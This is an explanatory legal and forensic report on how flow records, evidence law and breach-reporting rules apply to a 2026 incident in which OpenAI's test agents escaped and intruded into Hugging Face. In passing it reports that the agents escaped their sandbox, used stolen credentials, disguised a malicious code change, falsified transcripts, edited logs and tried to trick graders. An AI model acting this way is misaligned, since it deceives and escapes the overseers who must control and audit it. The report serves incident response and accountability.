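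The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One described how an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers had a second analysis agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern. The researchers expect that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors they found, but say they could not have covered so much material in six days without AI.

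The results differ partly because the tasks were different. Hugging Face mainly needed to know which commands ran and which credentials they touched. Much of that is easy to check, since decrypting a file with the wrong key normally produces nonsense. Wijk and colleagues asked why agents acted and how they cooperated, which requires judgement. Hugging Face's disclosure also included no error rate, so its analysis may have contained unreported mistakes.

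Responders can catch many errors by requiring the AI to cite the source and record number for every factual claim. A simple program can then check that the record exists and contains the quoted text, time and address. This catches invented evidence, but a person still has to judge whether the record supports the conclusion.

Comparing totals helps reveal missing data. The daily counts in noze's summary (3,779, 1,135, 7,677, 3,892 and 1,130) add up to 17,613, the total Hugging Face gives. A similar comparison between the input and the finished chart could have exposed the gap in the METR investigation sooner. Such a comparison would not detect an action that the AI had counted but misunderstood.

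People should also read a random sample of the records that the AI dismissed. If they read n records and find nothing relevant, they can be about 95% confident that the share of relevant records is below:

3 / n

With a sample of 300, about 1% of the records the AI dismissed could still be relevant. If it dismissed 10,000, that is about 100 records, and one could be the command that sent out a stolen file. Responders should therefore also compare the AI's list of transfers with the flow records. A person should look at every large unexplained flow, even if the AI found nothing suspicious.

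The logs may contain text that an agent wrote to mislead an automated reader. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes printed outputs intended to trick the software grading them, and similar text could mislead a model analysing the incident. The analysis model should work on copies, with no internet access and no permission to change records or revoke credentials. If it recommends leaving a credential active or a machine connected, someone should check the raw records first.

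## What do police and courts need from the records?

Hugging Face reported the July intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July, four days before anyone connected it with OpenAI. At that stage, police need records that identify the next company to ask while that company still has its own records. A court later needs someone who can explain how a recorder made the records and account for every copy. Flow records can meet both needs and tie traffic to an operator's systems. They cannot show that a person intended to break in, and computer-crime laws usually require proof of intent.

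### How do flow records help before there is a suspect?

The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general told OpenAI in a letter on 3 August that the report went to the FBI. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that the FBI declined to comment.

A flow record from the victim's network gives an outside address, and public registers list which company holds each block of addresses. Police can ask that company which customer was using the address. They also need to supply the port and the exact time, because many customers can share one address, and a cloud company may give an address to someone else minutes later. If the victim's clock is a minute slow, or the request leaves out the time zone, the company may name the wrong customer.

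In July, that company would mostly have been Modal. Modal would have named its customer, the owner of the hijacked sandbox, who was another victim. Police would then have had to trace the agents' connections to the sandbox, possibly through several more companies.

Each extra company that police have to ask adds delay. Suppose every company keeps connection records for 30 days and takes ten days to answer a request. Police who asked the first company on 16 July about traffic on 11 July would reach the second on 26 July, the third on 5 August and the fourth on 15 August. The fourth would have deleted its records for 11 July on 10 August, five days before the request arrived.

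### Which laws stop records from expiring?

Under preservation laws, a company first keeps the records, then hands them over only when police have obtained the legal authority to see them. The three most important sets of rules here are section 2703 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*; the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime (the Budapest Convention); and the EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which EUR-Lex's *Electronic evidence in criminal proceedings* summarises.

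| | US section 2703 | Budapest Convention | EU e-Evidence Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Preservation duty since 1996 | Since 2004, in countries that have ratified it | Applies from 18 August 2026, except in Denmark |
| Who asks whom | A government body asks a provider | One country asks another | A judge, or in some cases a prosecutor, orders a provider in another member state |
| How long the data stays | 90 days, plus 90 on a renewed request | At least 60 days for a foreign request | 60 days, plus 30, or longer if a request for the data follows |
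| How police get the data | Subpoena, court order or warrant, depending on the data | Usually a formal request between governments | An order to produce it within 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency |

A US preservation request does not need court approval. One sent on 16 July would have protected records until 14 October, and a renewal would have extended that to 12 January 2027. A request covers only records the provider already has, so it does not help if the provider never recorded connections or has already deleted the records.

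Police can use a subpoena to get a customer's name and means of payment, the times and lengths of sessions, and any temporary network address. The statute's list does not include traffic destinations or the number of bytes sent, so police would normally need a court order for flow records. To get one, they must offer "specific and articulable facts" suggesting that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation. The victim's own flow record can supply such facts, for example a large transfer to a known address at a known minute. Police do not need a court order if the customer consents, as the customer whose sandbox the agents hijacked could have done.

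Articles 17 and 30 of the Budapest Convention help police trace traffic through a long chain of companies. If one provider's preserved records show that another provider carried the traffic, the articles require quick disclosure of enough data to identify the other provider. Police can then send the next preservation request without waiting for the full records. The United States, the United Kingdom and nearly all EU countries have ratified the convention, but each country applies it through its own laws, so the speed of disclosure depends on those laws.

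The EU regulation would be faster, but it began to apply 36 days after the intrusion ended. McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation* confirms the start date and the exception for Denmark. Penalties can reach 2% of a provider's worldwide turnover. Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports significant implementation gaps in the Netherlands and many other member states. Conventus Law's *EU e-Evidence day one is approaching* explains that providers' duties took effect on schedule, although many countries had not yet passed the laws or named the authorities that the system needs. A provider could therefore face an order of uncertain validity.

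The US and EU laws concern records that providers keep about their customers, so they fit Modal and the relay operators. They probably do not cover OpenAI's flow records of its own research network, because OpenAI was not providing a service to anyone else there. For those records, authorities have to use an ordinary subpoena or search warrant, or rely on the general duty to keep evidence when a lawsuit is likely.

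The 15 attorneys general relied on that duty when they asked OpenAI to preserve all materials about the intrusion, its discovery and earlier incidents, and warned that a court could impose sanctions if it did not. In US federal civil cases, a judge can tell a jury to assume that lost data was unfavourable to the party that lost it only if that party meant to deprive its opponent of the data. Wiping a hijacked machine to stop an intrusion is therefore much easier to defend than wiping it to hide something, provided the company wrote down its reason at the time.

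The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) followed on 20 August and gave OpenAI until 14 September to respond. It demands the identity of every network, account, credential and device involved. If any relevant document no longer exists, OpenAI has to say who destroyed it, when, how and why. This requirement could cover logs on the worker nodes that OpenAI reimaged on 20 July, if nobody copied the logs first.

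### When will a court accept a flow record?

A US federal court asks first whether a record is authentic. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering the record must produce enough evidence for a jury to reasonably find that it is what the party claims. For machine records, Rule 901(b)(9) lets the party do this by describing the system and showing that it produces an accurate result. A test that sent a file of known size past the recorder would be good evidence of accuracy.

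Since December 2017, a written certificate from a qualified person can often replace testimony about authenticity. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generated. An engineer might certify that a named recorder at the edge of the network produced a set of flow records automatically, and explain how it counted bytes. Rule 902(14) covers a copy, which the engineer can usually certify by showing that its hash matches the original's. The other side must get reasonable notice and a chance to inspect the records.

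The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, notes that certified computer output can still be challenged as wrong. If AI agents had root access to the machine that made a log, the certificate might show only that the machine produced the log, not that its contents are accurate.

Hearsay is less of an obstacle. The rule generally excludes statements that a person made outside court when a party offers them to prove they are true, and a flow record contains no person's statement. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court decided that map coordinates Google Earth had generated automatically were not hearsay, but said that a label typed by a person would have been. By the same reasoning, a recorder's byte count is not hearsay. A responder's note that "the agent took 731 MB" is hearsay, but it may still qualify under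 an exception, such as the one for records that a business keeps routinely.

Agents' transcripts are harder to classify. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules considers the hearsay rule a poor fit for AI output because nobody can cross-examine an AI system. If courts apply this view to transcripts, the hearsay rule will not exclude an agent's written claim that it downloaded a file. The court will then need another way to judge whether the claim is true, such as a flow record of the download.

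People who analyse the records may have to testify in person. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors violated a defendant's right to confront witnesses when one forensic expert passed on another analyst's findings to the jury. If an outside specialist identifies which flows carried stolen data for the police, prosecutors will probably need that specialist at trial.

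### Is there a special rule for AI evidence?

No special federal rule for AI evidence is in force. Proposed Rule 707, which the committee put out for comment in August 2025, would have applied the reliability standards for expert witnesses to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert. The draft quoted in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* exempted "basic scientific instruments". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected that "machine-generated evidence", taken literally, includes even a computer printout.

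In May 2026 the committee narrowed the draft to artificial intelligence and decided not to advance it yet. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee planned to consult technical experts and practitioners on 15 October, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

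The narrower draft would probably not cover ordinary flow records, because it defines AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, and a recorder only counts packets. It would be much more likely to cover Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, which AI agents built from the sandbox log. The party offering that reconstruction would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it.

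The draft's notes suggest asking what records an AI system keeps and whether someone can reproduce or audit its output. Hugging Face used a model with downloadable weights on its own machines, so an expert could repeat the work years later if the company saved the exact model, settings and instructions. If a company used a commercial model, the provider might have withdrawn it by then.

The committee is also holding in reserve a draft rule on deepfakes, meaning convincing fakes made with AI. A party that challenged an item as an AI fabrication would first have to produce evidence that it was fabricated. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than Rule 901 sets. The drafters were thinking mainly of fake video and audio, but the wording covers text, so the rule could apply to a log in which an agent had inserted false entries.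 A challenger would use evidence like METR and Redwood's finding of falsified transcripts.

### Why is England reviewing its presumption about computers?

English criminal courts have been more trusting of computer records. Prosecutors had to prove that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records, until Parliament repealed the requirement in 1999. Courts then went back to presuming that the computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence of a fault.

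The Post Office cases showed how dangerous it can be for courts to presume that a computer was working correctly. Courts convicted more than 900 people who ran post office branches, using evidence from an accounting system called Horizon that showed money missing. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and that staff at Fujitsu, the supplier, could change branch accounts remotely without the branch knowing. In 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions, and in January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a review of the presumption.

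Defendants could seldom challenge the presumption that the computer system worked correctly, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence of faults. If an operator blames a person for what its AI agents did, that person could have the same problem. Where agents had administrator rights over a system, a court should not presume that its logs are sound, and the defence needs access to the records of who could change those logs.

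The US approach is formally stricter, but the difference can be small in practice because the threshold for authenticity is low and the other side may not challenge an engineer's certificate if it cannot afford an expert.

### What must a custodian document?

The custodian is whoever holds the evidence at a given time. ISO/IEC 27037, an international standard from 2012 on handling digital evidence, calls for a chain-of-custody record that gives each item a unique identifier. The record shows who accessed the item, when and where, who took it out of storage and on whose authority, and any unavoidable change to it. For flow records, a custodian should document the following:

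| Item | What to write down | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Collection method | Which recorder, where it was, its sampling and timeout settings, and the exact search used to export the records | The other side argues that the export left something out |
| Hashes | A SHA-256 hash of each file at export and after every copy | Nobody can prove that the court's copy matches the first one |
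| Clock offset | The recorder's measured difference from UTC, and whether the times in the file include a correction | Someone corrects the same error twice |
| Access | Each person who opened the files, with the time and reason | An unexplained gap suggests an opportunity to alter them |
| Transfers | Who gave the files to whom, when, how and on whose authority | Two versions circulate and nobody knows which came first |
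| Changes | Any conversion or repair, who did it and why | A harmless change of format looks like tampering |

US courts often admit evidence despite a small gap in the chain of custody and let the jury decide how much the gap matters. A gap is more damaging when the company holding the records is itself under investigation, as OpenAI is in Alabama. In that case, a hash that an outsider received before the dispute began is much stronger evidence than one the company calculated while preparing its response.

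The subpoena asks for the time zone of each file and an MD5 hash "created during processing". That hash can reveal changes made after processing, but not before it. Researchers can produce two different files with the same MD5 hash, so a custodian should add a SHA-256 hash. The subpoena requires most documents as images of printed pages, but databases in their original format, with any instructions needed to read them. This exception matters because millions of flow records would be almost useless as page images.

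Somebody must also swear that the documents are authentic, and that none in OpenAI's possession have been "mutilated, falsified, or by any other means altered". Nobody at OpenAI could safely swear to this if it is read literally, because its agents had falsified transcript entries and edited logs. To be accurate, the person swearing would have to state that the transcripts are the ones OpenAI's systems produced, and separately list the entries known to be false.

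### Can the records show who is responsible?

Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, expects regulators and litigants to ask which system took an action, under whose authority, and with what permissions. Flow records help answer the first question because, together with a provider's account records, they can establish that traffic came from a network OpenAI controlled. Answering the other two requires access settings, approvals and messages between staff.

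Intent is even harder to establish. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), generally requires that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. OpenAI describes its agents' actions as unintended. Alston & Bird (2026) observe that a person who knowingly did the same things would be committing a crime, but that the question is more complex when the actor is an agent. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) noted in August that no court had yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion.

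One proposed theory of criminal liability is based on recklessness. Under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, it is an offence to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and recklessly cause damage. A prosecutor could argue that it is reckless to connect a capable hacking model to outside networks with its safeguards off. This seems a weak basis for a criminal case, because the prosecutor would still have to prove that the unauthorised access was intentional.

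The CFAA defines damage as harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems. Copying the 731 MB file left the original intact, so a flow record of the download would not prove damage. Logs of changes would be better evidence, such as those showing that agents modified one of Hugging Face's private code repositories on 13 July.

Cohen and colleagues also cite the conviction of Robert Morris, a graduate student whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers in 1988. Schneier asked in August why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI, and how its case differed from Morris's. One difference is that Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI had tried, inadequately, to keep its agents away from outside computers. The appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove Morris intended to enter the computers, but not that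 he intended the resulting damage.

A case is easier when the operator clearly meant its agent to visit a website, as Perplexity, an AI company, did in its dispute with Amazon under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). In March 2026 a federal court barred Perplexity from using its browser agent to help Amazon's customers shop. Wu discusses the dispute in a commentary.

English law has a similar gap. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026) explains that the basic offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person to intend to secure access and to know that it is unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) doubts that this intent was present, and asks whether it should be a crime to release a dangerous system recklessly or negligently. The Act has another offence that covers recklessness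 about impairing a computer, but it also requires the person to know that what they are doing is unauthorised.

Evidence of what staff knew could change the legal analysis. Under most US criminal statutes, as Just Security explains, a person acts knowingly if they are aware of the facts that make their conduct criminal, even if they do not know it is illegal. What OpenAI's responders learned from the port sweep on 27 June makes a later escape look foreseeable, but that is far from knowing that agents were inside Hugging Face. The case would be very different if somebody had known that on 11 July and let the tests continue. Proof of that knowledge would be in alerts, tickets and staff messages. The Alabama subpoena covers all materials about OpenAI's awareness of the intrusion and the names of staff who raised concerns about testing.

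In June 2026 an executive order told the US Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Such an order can affect which cases prosecutors pursue, but they must still prove intent.

Civil claims may be more practical. Legal experts quoted in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect lawsuits to rest mainly on negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Flow records are more useful here because the victim has to prove what the agents did and what harm resulted. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to reduce a model's safeguards, including the risks considered and who approved it. A careful company could use that record in its defense, but the record could also show that staff foresaw the danger and went ahead.

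### Can lawyers keep a forensic report private?

OpenAI reports that technical experts, including CrowdStrike, helped its outside lawyers. This arrangement is common after a breach, partly because it may let a company withhold the experts' work from legal opponents. US law protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and it separately protects documents a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit.

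Neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection covers the underlying facts. If a recorder made records of data flows in the normal course of business, OpenAI cannot withhold them just because a lawyer's expert later analysed them. It may be able to withhold the expert's conclusions about which flows carried stolen data.

Hiring experts through a law firm does not guarantee that their reports will be protected from disclosure. After a breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court in 2020 ordered the bank to hand over a report by the security company Mandiant, although the bank's lawyers had directed the work. The court found that the bank would have needed a similar report even without a lawsuit. The bank had also shared Mandiant's report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant.

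Legal privilege can discourage companies from sharing what they learn. If OpenAI gave a privileged report to Hugging Face, OpenAI might lose the right to withhold the report from others, and the two companies could still face each other in court. Giving the report to the FBI carries a similar risk, because most federal appeals courts do not let a company withhold a document from private opponents after disclosing it to the government. If CrowdStrike's analysis is privileged, outsiders may never learn which of OpenAI's findings it checked or which records it used.

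The subpoena requires OpenAI to list the date, author, recipients and subject of each document it withholds as privileged, and to preserve the original. Alabama can then dispute a claim of privilege without having read the document.

A company can avoid much of the conflict by commissioning two teams. One collects the records, hashes them and writes a factual timeline for responders, victims and police. The other advises the lawyers on liability. The company needs to separate them at the start because a court will look at why each document was written and who received it.

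## Which reporting deadlines depend on knowing what left?

Most of the main reporting deadlines start when an organisation becomes aware of an incident, and none depends on knowing exactly what data left. The first report can leave the amount unspecified. Records of data flows affect whether the organisation has to report, how many people it has to warn, and what figures it can give later. The state laws for AI developers barely cover stolen data, so a large theft that causes no wider harm may not be reportable under them.

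### The rules in December 2026

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data, and the NIS2 directive sets cybersecurity duties for sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing. In the United States, public companies report major events to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on Form 8-K. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will also require essential services to report cyber incidents. The last four rows of the table cover AI developers.

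| Rule | Who must report | What starts the clock | How long | What the report must state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | The organisation that decides how the personal data is used | Awareness of a breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours, where feasible | Nature of the breach, approximate numbers of people and records, likely consequences, response |
| NIS2, Article 23 | Organisations in listed sectors, under national laws | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a notification, one more month for a final report | First any suspected malicious cause, then severity and impact, then full details and likely root cause |
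| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Most US public companies | The company's decision that the incident is material | Four business days | Material aspects of the incident's nature, scope, timing and impact |
| CIRCIA (**not yet in force**) | Covered critical infrastructure organisations | Reasonable belief that a qualifying incident occurred, or payment of a ransom | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom | Affected systems, estimated dates, kinds of information accessed |
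| EU AI Act, Article 73 (**high-risk rules postponed to December 2027 or later**) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A likely causal link to the system, with an outer limit that runs from awareness | At most 15 days; 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No fixed list in the article |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the general-purpose AI code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models; the code binds only its signatories | Under the code, awareness of the model's involvement | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 5 days under the code for a serious cybersecurity breach | Under the code, dates, harm, chain of events and the model involved |
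| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Date, why it qualifies, a short description, whether it involved internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act (**from 1 January 2027**) | Developers of frontier models | Determination that a critical safety incident occurred | 72 hours | The same four items as in California |

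CIRCIA has no start date yet. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on 10 November that the final rule had been under White House review since 1 October. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA estimated that its 2024 proposal might cover 316,000 organisations by 2033, according to Jenner & Block's *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule*. Many commenters wanted a narrower scope, so the final number could be much lower.

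In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's deadline for reporting a breach from 72 hours to 96, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. In late July 2026 the proposal was still awaiting a committee decision in the European Parliament, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*, and the 72-hour deadline still applied.

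The similarly named Digital Omnibus on AI is already law. The EU published it on 24 July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (EUR-Lex, 2026). It delays the rules for high-risk AI systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 has little practical effect until those dates, because the delayed rules include those for deciding which systems are high-risk.

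The wording of New York's trigger should be checked before anyone relies on it, because the source for it predates the final amendment. That source, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), describes a deadline that runs from the determination that an incident has occurred. The law firm Wiley confirms the 72 hours and the start date in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. IRMI, an insurance publisher, lists the four items a report must contain. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

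### What counts as an incident for an AI developer?

California's law covers four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident
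- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

This list does not include the theft of a customer database. Flow records could help with the first item, because the weights of a frontier model are so large that even a sampling recorder would detect them leaving. For the last item, a developer would learn much more from transcripts, including any false entries in them, than from flow records.

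The EU also defines serious incidents by harm. In the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance, a serious incident is one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious damage to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A leak of medical records could qualify as a breach of fundamental rights, but a leak of source code is harder to fit under any of these harms.

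That guidance does not cover the duties of companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. The code of practice for those companies lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately, including cyberattacks and a model copying out its own weights. The AI Act also exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market, so it is unclear how far these duties apply to an internal test like ExploitGym.

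### How do flow records affect each trigger?

Under the GDPR, regulators treat an organisation as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. After a first alert, the organisation may investigate briefly before the 72-hour reporting period starts. Good flow records shorten this investigation, since a search for unusual transfers can take minutes if the records are all in one store. Poor records do not entitle an organisation to more time, because it is also expected under the GDPR to have the means to find out promptly whether a breach has happened.

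A reporting deadline can also start when an outsider tells the victim about the breach. If an operator calls a victim and shows that its AI agents hold the victim's customer data, the victim is aware from that moment. A cloud company that processes data for others must tell its customers about a breach without undue delay, and does not have to assess the risk first.

The SEC's reporting deadline runs from when a company determines that an incident is material, which it must do "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. An incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The amount of data taken is a weak guide to materiality, because a few kilobytes of stolen secrets can matter more than 731 MB of benchmark material. When the SEC adopted the rule, it explained that a company may know enough to call an incident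 material before it knows the incident's full extent, for example if intruders reached its most valuable information.

A provider of a high-risk system must report immediately once it establishes that the system probably caused the incident. In any case, it must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, according to the original text of the Act in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*. An operator's flow records could establish the causal link by showing that traffic to the victim came from the agents' network. The address and time of the traffic matter more here than its size.

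**Occurrence.** None of the deadlines in the table runs from the moment data leaves. Most of the reports must still include the date of the incident, and log retention periods run from that date, so an organisation may delete the relevant logs before its report is due. Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* puts the time between the agents' reported escape and OpenAI's attribution at roughly ten days. OpenAI's later chronology puts the escape at 00:06 on 8 July, which makes the gap more than twelve days. A company that deleted flow records after a week could have met a 72-hour deadline and had no record of the escape to report.

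### What may the first report leave open?

Nearly all of these rules let an organisation report in stages.

| Rule | What the first report can leave open | What comes later |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Exact numbers, and anything the organisation has not yet established | The missing information, without undue further delay |
| NIS2 | At 24 hours, almost everything except a suspected malicious cause and possible effects in other countries | A first assessment of severity and impact at 72 hours, then a detailed description a month after that |
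| SEC | Required details the company has not determined, if the filing states that they are missing | An amended filing within four business days of determining them |
| General-purpose AI code | The root cause | Updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |
| SB 53 | Any figures | An amended report, if the developer chooses to file one |

Article 23 of NIS2, in the official text on EUR-Lex, also requires indicators of compromise at 72 hours if they are available. These are clues, such as network addresses, that help others find the same intruder. Flow records can supply them quickly, and other organisations can search for an address even if nobody has worked out what data was sent to it. If the incident is still going on when the final report is due, the organisation files a progress report instead, then files the final report within a month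 of dealing with the incident.

None of the rules asks for a number of bytes. The GDPR asks for approximate numbers of people and records, so an organisation has to convert. Suppose 16 MB left and a customer table uses 400 bytes for each person:

16,000,000 / 400 = 40,000 people

If the agent first compressed the table to a fifth of its size, the same transfer could hold 200,000 people's details. A database log showing that the agent read 12,000 rows would give a much better answer than either figure. Investigators could then use the flow record to check whether the log is plausible.

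Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July was a public blog post, but it resembles a first-stage report because it left open whether the intrusion had touched customer data. Hugging Face later identified five datasets, and Elastic, a security company, describes the customer content in them as challenge solutions for ExploitGym and CyberGym.

### Two clocks for July 2026

The July dates illustrate how much the choice of trigger can matter. They do not imply that any reporting rule applied to OpenAI or Hugging Face, or that either company missed a deadline.

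| | Clock started by the alert | Clock started by the attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Sunday 19 July, 12:03 UTC | Monday 20 July |
| End of 72 hours | Wednesday 22 July, 12:03 UTC | Thursday 23 July, at the same time of day |
| What OpenAI knew at the start | Unusual identity-related activity in its own research systems | Credentials, a hostname and an outside account that connected its agents with Hugging Face |
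| What a report based only on that could describe | A possible break-in at OpenAI | An intrusion into another company as well |

The two deadlines are about a day apart because the attribution came quickly. Both fall after 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) published its preliminary findings, so a report under either could have named Hugging Face. If the companies had not compared credentials until August, the report due by the first deadline would have described an internal problem, and the clock for the second would not have started.

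Neither deadline would have produced a full account. OpenAI did not disclose until 28 July that its agents had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four outside services. The code of practice's five-day deadline, counted from 20 July, would have ended on 25 July, also before that disclosure.

A regulator could also argue that the clock started on 27 June, when OpenAI's responders traced a port sweep to agents in the same series of tests, though this argument would be weak under the GDPR because nothing that day suggested that personal data was at risk. A 72-hour deadline counted from then would have passed on 30 June, eleven days before the agents ran code on Hugging Face's production systems. Keeping good records therefore has a disadvantage, because they also preserve evidence of what an organisation could have known, and when.

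### What if nobody can trust the records?

An organisation without reliable records can assume the worst and notify widely, or wait for better evidence and risk being late.

For reports to regulators, the GDPR strongly favours the first option. Organisations must report a breach unless it is unlikely to put people at risk, and an organisation with no usable logs will struggle to show that. Regulators do not penalise a report about an incident that turns out not to be a breach. Failing to report one can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under NIS2, notifying does not in itself increase an organisation's liability.

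Warning the public has greater drawbacks. Suppose an agent had access to a database of two million customers and read 12,000 rows. The company would write to 12,000 people if it had a trustworthy log, but otherwise it might have to write to all two million, and more than 99% would be warned needlessly. People who receive many such letters may ignore the one that matters. The GDPR requires a company to tell individuals only if the risk to them is high, but a company that does not know whose data left has to make that judgement for everyone.

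Missing records can also increase the number of regulators a company must notify. A company with an establishment in the EU normally reports a cross-border breach to one lead authority. A company with no EU establishment has to notify the authority in every member state where affected people live, so if it does not know who those people are, it may have to notify the authorities in all member states.

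On 16 July, Hugging Face recommended that users replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts, and it promised to contact affected parties directly. Combining a broad precaution with narrower notices seems a sensible compromise when replacing a token takes a minute, but it would work less well for medical records, which nobody can replace.

Companies have both over-reported and understated incidents to US investors. After Item 1.05 took effect in December 2023, several companies used it to report incidents they had not found to be material. In May 2024, a senior SEC official asked companies to report such incidents under a different item, so that investors could tell which ones mattered. That October, the SEC fined four technology companies under older disclosure rules for playing down breaches connected with the software maker SolarWinds. One of them, Unisys, paid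 $4 million. It had described its cybersecurity risks as hypothetical although it knew that intruders had taken gigabytes of data.

The EU's proposed reform could make under-reporting more common than over-reporting. It would extend the deadline by 24 hours and require reports to regulators only for breaches that are likely to pose a high risk. Doubt about what data left is usually a reason to report under the present test, but under the proposed one, an organisation that cannot tell what left might conclude that it has no evidence of a high risk and not report. An organisation could more easily reach that conclusion in good faith if an agent had destroyed most of the records.

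### Are early figures worth reporting?

The best argument against short deadlines is that early figures are often wrong. A figure that is too low may reassure people who are in danger, and one that is too high may cause needless alarm. Preparing a report also takes analysts away from the investigation. To avoid this, *NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110* limits the early warning to essential information and says governments should ensure that reporting does not divert staff from handling the incident.

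Extending the deadline to the proposed 96 hours might not help much. A lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026) welcomes the extension but expects it to make "very little difference" for most companies, because first reports will remain "very high-level of necessity" and the details will follow.

Okta, which makes login software, had to correct an early figure in 2023. It first reported that an intruder in its customer support system had accessed files belonging to 134 customers, fewer than 1% of the total. Its staff later recreated the reports the intruder had downloaded and noticed that the recorded size of one download was larger than their copy, because they had applied a filter that the intruder had not used. The full file listed everyone who used the support system. Okta published a correction in late November, about five weeks after first disclosing the breach. Comparing the file sizes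 earlier could have caught the mistake before Okta published the low figure.

Companies usually give a range, state what it covers, and date every correction. A company might write that as of 22 July, records from two of its three exits show that between 15.6 and 16.1 MB left, and that it has no records for the third. Disclosing the missing records is most important, because without that disclosure readers may take the upper figure as a maximum when the true total could be far higher.

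OpenAI's July post is a fair example of dated corrections. The company added updates dated 28 and 29 July above the original text, which it left in place. OpenAI originally described the more capable of the two models as "pre-release", then explained in the first update that the model was an internal prototype it never intended to release. Readers can see what changed and when. But anyone who quotes only the original paragraph will repeat the outdated description, so a short note beside the original sentence would help.

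State laws for AI developers allow for uncertainty in a narrower case, when an outsider has modified a frontier model. The developer's report may then describe the limits of what it knows about the incident, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). This allowance would suit a model with downloadable weights, whose developer has no records of the network it ran on.

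### Does any law require tamper-evident logs or flow records?

The EU AI Act requires neither. Three of its articles deal with logs of high-risk systems:

- Article 12 requires that the system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works.
- Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs, if they control them, for at least six months.
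- Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system.

Keeping the logs for six months would have been long enough for the July investigation. But these are the AI system's own logs, which an agent may be able to influence, and none of the three articles mentions network traffic or detecting alterations. Another article requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to exploit their weaknesses. A regulator could argue that this includes protecting the logs, but the article does not mention the system itself changing them.

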